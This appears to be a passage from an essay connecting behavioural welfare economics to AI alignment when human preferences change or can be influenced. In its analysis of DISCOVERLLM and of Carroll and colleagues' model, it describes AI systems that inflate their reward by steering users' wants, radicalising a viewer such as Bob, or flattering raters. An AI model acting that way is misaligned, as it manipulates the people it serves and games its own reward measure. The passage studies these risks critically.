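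Suppose a man takes cake when cake is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and fruit when fruit is at the front. The rule leaves cake and fruit unranked. If he takes either of them over a stale sandwich in both layouts, they both rank above the sandwich. To rank cake against fruit, an economist would have to throw out one of the layouts. Bernheim and Rangel allow this when there is evidence of a mistake, such as a sign that hid the fruit. Each new way of presenting a choice can only remove rankings, so an economist who keeps looking for inconsistency may be left with few.

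Many behavioural economists go further and try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this assumes a rational agent inside each person, trapped in an outer psychological shell. That assumption is doubtful, because even with perfect attention, logic and self-control, the man at the counter would still have to pick something. If seeing the nearer dish makes him hungrier for it, he has made no reasoning error, and his choice may still depend on the layout.

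*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification without the inner agent. It separates procedural rationality, which roughly concerns how well someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Economists could then purify a person's preferences by asking what they would be if they were coherent. But preferences can often be made coherent in more than one way. The woman whose two choices conflicted in Allais's problem could have become either consistently cautious or consistently bold, and coherence alone doesn't determine which.

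According to *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, the rival approaches differ mainly in which of two principles they use to infer what is good for people. One principle is that a person's good doesn't depend on context, such as the layout of a counter. The other is consumer sovereignty, under which a person's own choices determine what is good for them. If a man chooses cake only when it is nearer to him on the counter, an economist has to overrule him on some days or accept that cake is better for him when it is nearer. More observations of his choices wouldn't settle which of these to do.

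### An assistant that helps intents form

All these models start from a person whose preferences are complete, or look for such a person underneath. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DISCOVERLLM*, start from someone whose intents are still incomplete. Their simulated user begins with a few vague intents, such as a poem with an animal in it, and forms more specific ones as an AI system shows her possibilities. After each response from the system, her set of intents $S_t$ grows by this rule:

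$$S_{t+1} = S_t \cup (L_t \cap E_t)$$

Here $L_t$ contains the refinements she would accept but hasn't thought of yet, and $E_t$ contains everything the response includes a direct question about or an example of. A refinement joins her set only if it is in both. If she wants an animal and the system writes about a dog, she may realise that she wants a pet. She can express only the intents she has already formed, so she can't yet ask for a cat and might just ask for a different pet.

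Kim and colleagues trained assistants on conversations with a language model that simulated the user. An assistant earned a point for each intent the user discovered, minus a penalty for long replies. The trained assistants helped users discover more intents than the best alternatives did in most tests, often by 10% or more. Assistants that mainly asked clarifying questions did worse, partly because the simulation's rules prevent users from answering an open question about an intent they haven't formed.

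The researchers then asked 75 people to write a story, a poem or a personal essay with one of three assistants. The share who rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10 was 84% for the trained assistant, 80% for the standard model it was built on, and 72% for the standard model with instructions to help people discover what they wanted. These percentages fit 21, 20 and 18 people in groups of 25, so the trained assistant probably received one more high rating than the standard model.

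Some participants felt that the trained assistant had understood them, and one wrote that it "anticipated what I was thinking". They would feel this way if the assistant had found an intent they already had, but they might also if they had liked a suggestion and come to think of it as their own.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their rule treats every intent as latent, so the system can uncover only what the user was already disposed to want. Under that assumption, the order of the suggestions doesn't affect the final set of intents, provided that every refinement eventually comes up. The rule only adds to the set, so a user who sees a dog and then a cat ends up with the same intents as one who sees the cat first.

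If the system creates intents, the order of its suggestions can matter a lot. A woman with no preference among pets might settle on a dog because the system suggested a dog first, while another woman just like her settles on a cat because she saw that first. A company that used the same reward with real users would give the assistant a point in both cases for helping someone discover what she wanted. The assistant could then earn more points by suggesting whatever people accept most readily. The user study can't rule out that suggestions create intents, because nobody varied them at random to see whether people's final intents followed.

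The rule also assumes that people never abandon an intent. If a woman asks for free verse and later wants the poem to rhyme, her set of intents contains both, and no poem can satisfy it. Letting the rule delete intents would solve that problem, but the reward is the change in the number of intents, so swapping free verse for rhyme would earn nothing. If a draft made her realise that she didn't want an animal in the poem, the assistant would lose a point, even though the draft may have been very useful to her.

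Kim and colleagues found real reversals in only 4 of the 75 conversations in their user study, including a switch from fantasy to realism. But they checked by hand only the conversations that a language model had flagged, so they would have missed any reversal the model didn't flag. The task also took only about 15 minutes on average, while someone planning a kitchen or a career for months has far more time to drop an aim.

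### An assistant that changes the values it is scored by

A user whose intents all exist in advance can't be steered towards new ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model people who can be steered, as the people who spent a month talking to ChatGPT may have been. At each step, a person is in a cognitive state $\theta$, which covers anything that affects how she judges an outcome, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's action $a$ can change both the state of the world $s$ and the state of the person:

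$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\,\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

In models that let the objective move, each cognitive state has its own reward function, so a person can score the same event differently before and after the system has influenced her. Someone then has to decide which of these scores to add up.

A hypothetical music app chooses what a woman hears for two weeks. A week of pop is always worth 5 to her. A week of free jazz is worth 2 at first, but after she has listened to it for a week, another week is worth 10. The app could also play a week of each, but that is not the best plan by any of the standards below.

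| Whose values the app uses | Pop for both weeks | Jazz for both weeks | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hers at the time | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 10 = 12 | Jazz |
| Hers at the start | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Pop |
| Hers at the end | 5 + 5 = 10 | 10 + 10 = 20 | Jazz |

Some information about her would help. She might have recalibrated, like the man with the kidney stone, and be rating more generously in the second week. If her 10 is a 7 on her old scale, jazz scores 9 by her values at the time, and pop scores higher. Or Stigler and Becker might be right about her, and she has only learned to hear what is happening in the music. If skilled listening was worth 10 to her from the start, her initial values also give jazz 12 points, and the standards rank the plans the same way.

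But suppose she used to want comfort from music and now wants to be surprised. The app already has every number in the table and can predict her reactions perfectly. Measuring further how much she likes pop or jazz would not settle whether the app should serve her earlier wish for comfort or her current wish for surprise.

Carroll and colleagues make this point with two stories that use the same numbers. In one, Bob doesn't want conspiracy videos. Being left alone is worth 10 to him each round, and a video is worth −100. But one video turns him into a believer, who values each further video at 100. Judged by the values he holds in each round, showing him videos for three rounds scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and leaving him alone scores 30, so an app that maximized this total would make him a conspiracy theorist.

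In the other story, Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Most people would probably want the trainer to nudge Diana and the app to leave Bob alone. Since the numbers are the same in both stories, no formula that uses only those numbers can give both results.

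Carroll and colleagues argue that companies already choose a standard without saying so. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come closest to using the values people hold at the time. RLHF can come closest to using their values at the end, because raters judge a reply after reading it, which rewards replies that flatter or persuade them. A company that learns someone's preferences once and then trains a system on them uses the values that person held at the start. These comparisons are simplified, but they show that a company makes this choice even if it never considers the question.

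Making the system look less far ahead doesn't help much either. A music app that looks only one week ahead plays pop, since 5 is more than 2, and never changes the listener's taste. But short-sighted systems can change people in other ways. Clickbait gets a click today but makes readers trust the site less tomorrow, and only a system that looks further ahead would take that loss of trust into account.

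Under one of the eight standards that Carroll and colleagues compare, a plan passes only if every version of the person that the system could bring about rates it at least as highly as what would have happened without the system. Bernheim and Rangel apply the same caution to different ways of presenting a choice. If the woman would have played pop anyway, jazz fails because it scores 4 by her initial values and pop scores 10. If she would have sat in silence, which scores 0, pop and jazz both pass, and the standard gives no reason to prefer either. If doing nothing is the only plan that passes, as with Bob and Diana, having the system makes no difference.

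Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, call this standard too conservative, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is. Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and they propose limits on that influence. For example, the person shouldn't end up too dissatisfied with the process that changed her. But both the jazz convert and Bob would easily pass that test.

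Kanwal and Tran therefore also want to limit how far a system can shift someone's preferences. The value the woman placed on jazz rose by 8 points, so a limit of 5 would stop the app but a limit of 10 wouldn't. Someone has to set the limit, and one strict enough to protect Bob would also prevent a system from getting Diana off the couch.

### Whose values should count

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit land and plans to give it to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. Many readers feel that she should keep the promise, which supports giving authority to the initial self.

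But an assistant that always did so would hold people to whatever they wanted when they started using it. If a man who comes to a therapy chatbot approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought, the chatbot would encourage them. Such an assistant might also push people into lives they hate. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. An assistant that served his initial values would make him a poet and keep him one. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people sometimes can't know what a new life, such as being a parent, would be like for them until they are living it.

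The later self has that knowledge, which is the best argument for letting it judge. But an assistant that needs only the later self's approval can get it by changing the person, as Bob's app did. It is also unclear how much later the judgment should come, since the woman who loves jazz after two weeks may be sick of it after two years.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that people take a weighted average of their different selves' values, as a group might combine its members' values. In the music example, jazz scores 4 by the woman's initial values and 20 by her final ones, while pop scores 10 by both. Jazz therefore wins if her initial self gets less than 62.5% of the weight. This is better than ignoring one self completely, but the answer depends on the weights and on whether 10 points mean the same to both selves. The self who loves jazz also exists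 only if the app plays it, so it isn't obvious that her values should count in deciding whether to create her. And any weights chosen in advance would treat Bob and Diana alike.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) gives a reason to treat Diana and Bob differently. Callard considers people who are trying to acquire a value they don't yet have, such as a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music but knows she doesn't yet. The student is working to become her later self, so that self's values don't simply override her current ones. Diana may want to be someone who exercises, even while she resents the nudge, whereas Bob doesn't want to be a conspiracy theorist.

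The objection is that assistants would have to recognise aspirations, which people can usually describe only vaguely. A company that sells exercise programmes has a strong incentive to conclude that its customers aspire to exercise. An assistant could also instil an aspiration before offering to help with it. And an appeal to aspiration does not help with someone like the woman with the app, who had no wish to change her taste in either direction.

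In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems should follow norms suited to their role, which the people affected could agree on, instead of trying to satisfy preferences. This standard also distinguishes a personal trainer from a video app. Nudging tired clients is part of the trainer's job, as clients know when they sign up, while nobody asks a video app to change their view of the world. People already judge human professionals this way. A travel agent should tell a customer about a 19-hour layover, and she shouldn't cultivate his taste for hotels that pay her commission, even if he would come to like them.

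But some roles hardly have norms yet, and people disagree about what those norms should be. A chatbot that someone confides in every night might be held to the norms for a friend, a therapist, or a diary. Even a clear role leaves many choices open. For example, an honest and attentive music app could still play either pop or jazz. Once enough people have grown up with AI systems, those systems could also change the norms.

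The most practical proposal is to write people's goals down and revisit them. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes a lasting record, shared with AI systems at work, that links each task to the larger goals it serves. The record separates goals the person has endorsed from goals the system has inferred, and keeps a history of changes. A music app with such a record could show the woman that she asked for something restful in March, and that she started playing jazz in April after the app recommended it. She could then decide whether she wanted the change.

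Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks. Goals go out of date, and asking people to confirm every change would tire them. An employer could use the record to monitor staff or to decide which goals staff should pursue. In research that Molinaro and colleagues cite, people also often omitted objectives that they later recognised as important.

Revisiting the record also brings back the problem the record was meant to solve, because the person revisiting it is always the later self. The history of changes helps by showing her what she used to want and what happened in between. But the app has to ask her what she wants before it influences her, because if it waits until she has had a week of jazz, the first goal in her record will be one the app gave her.
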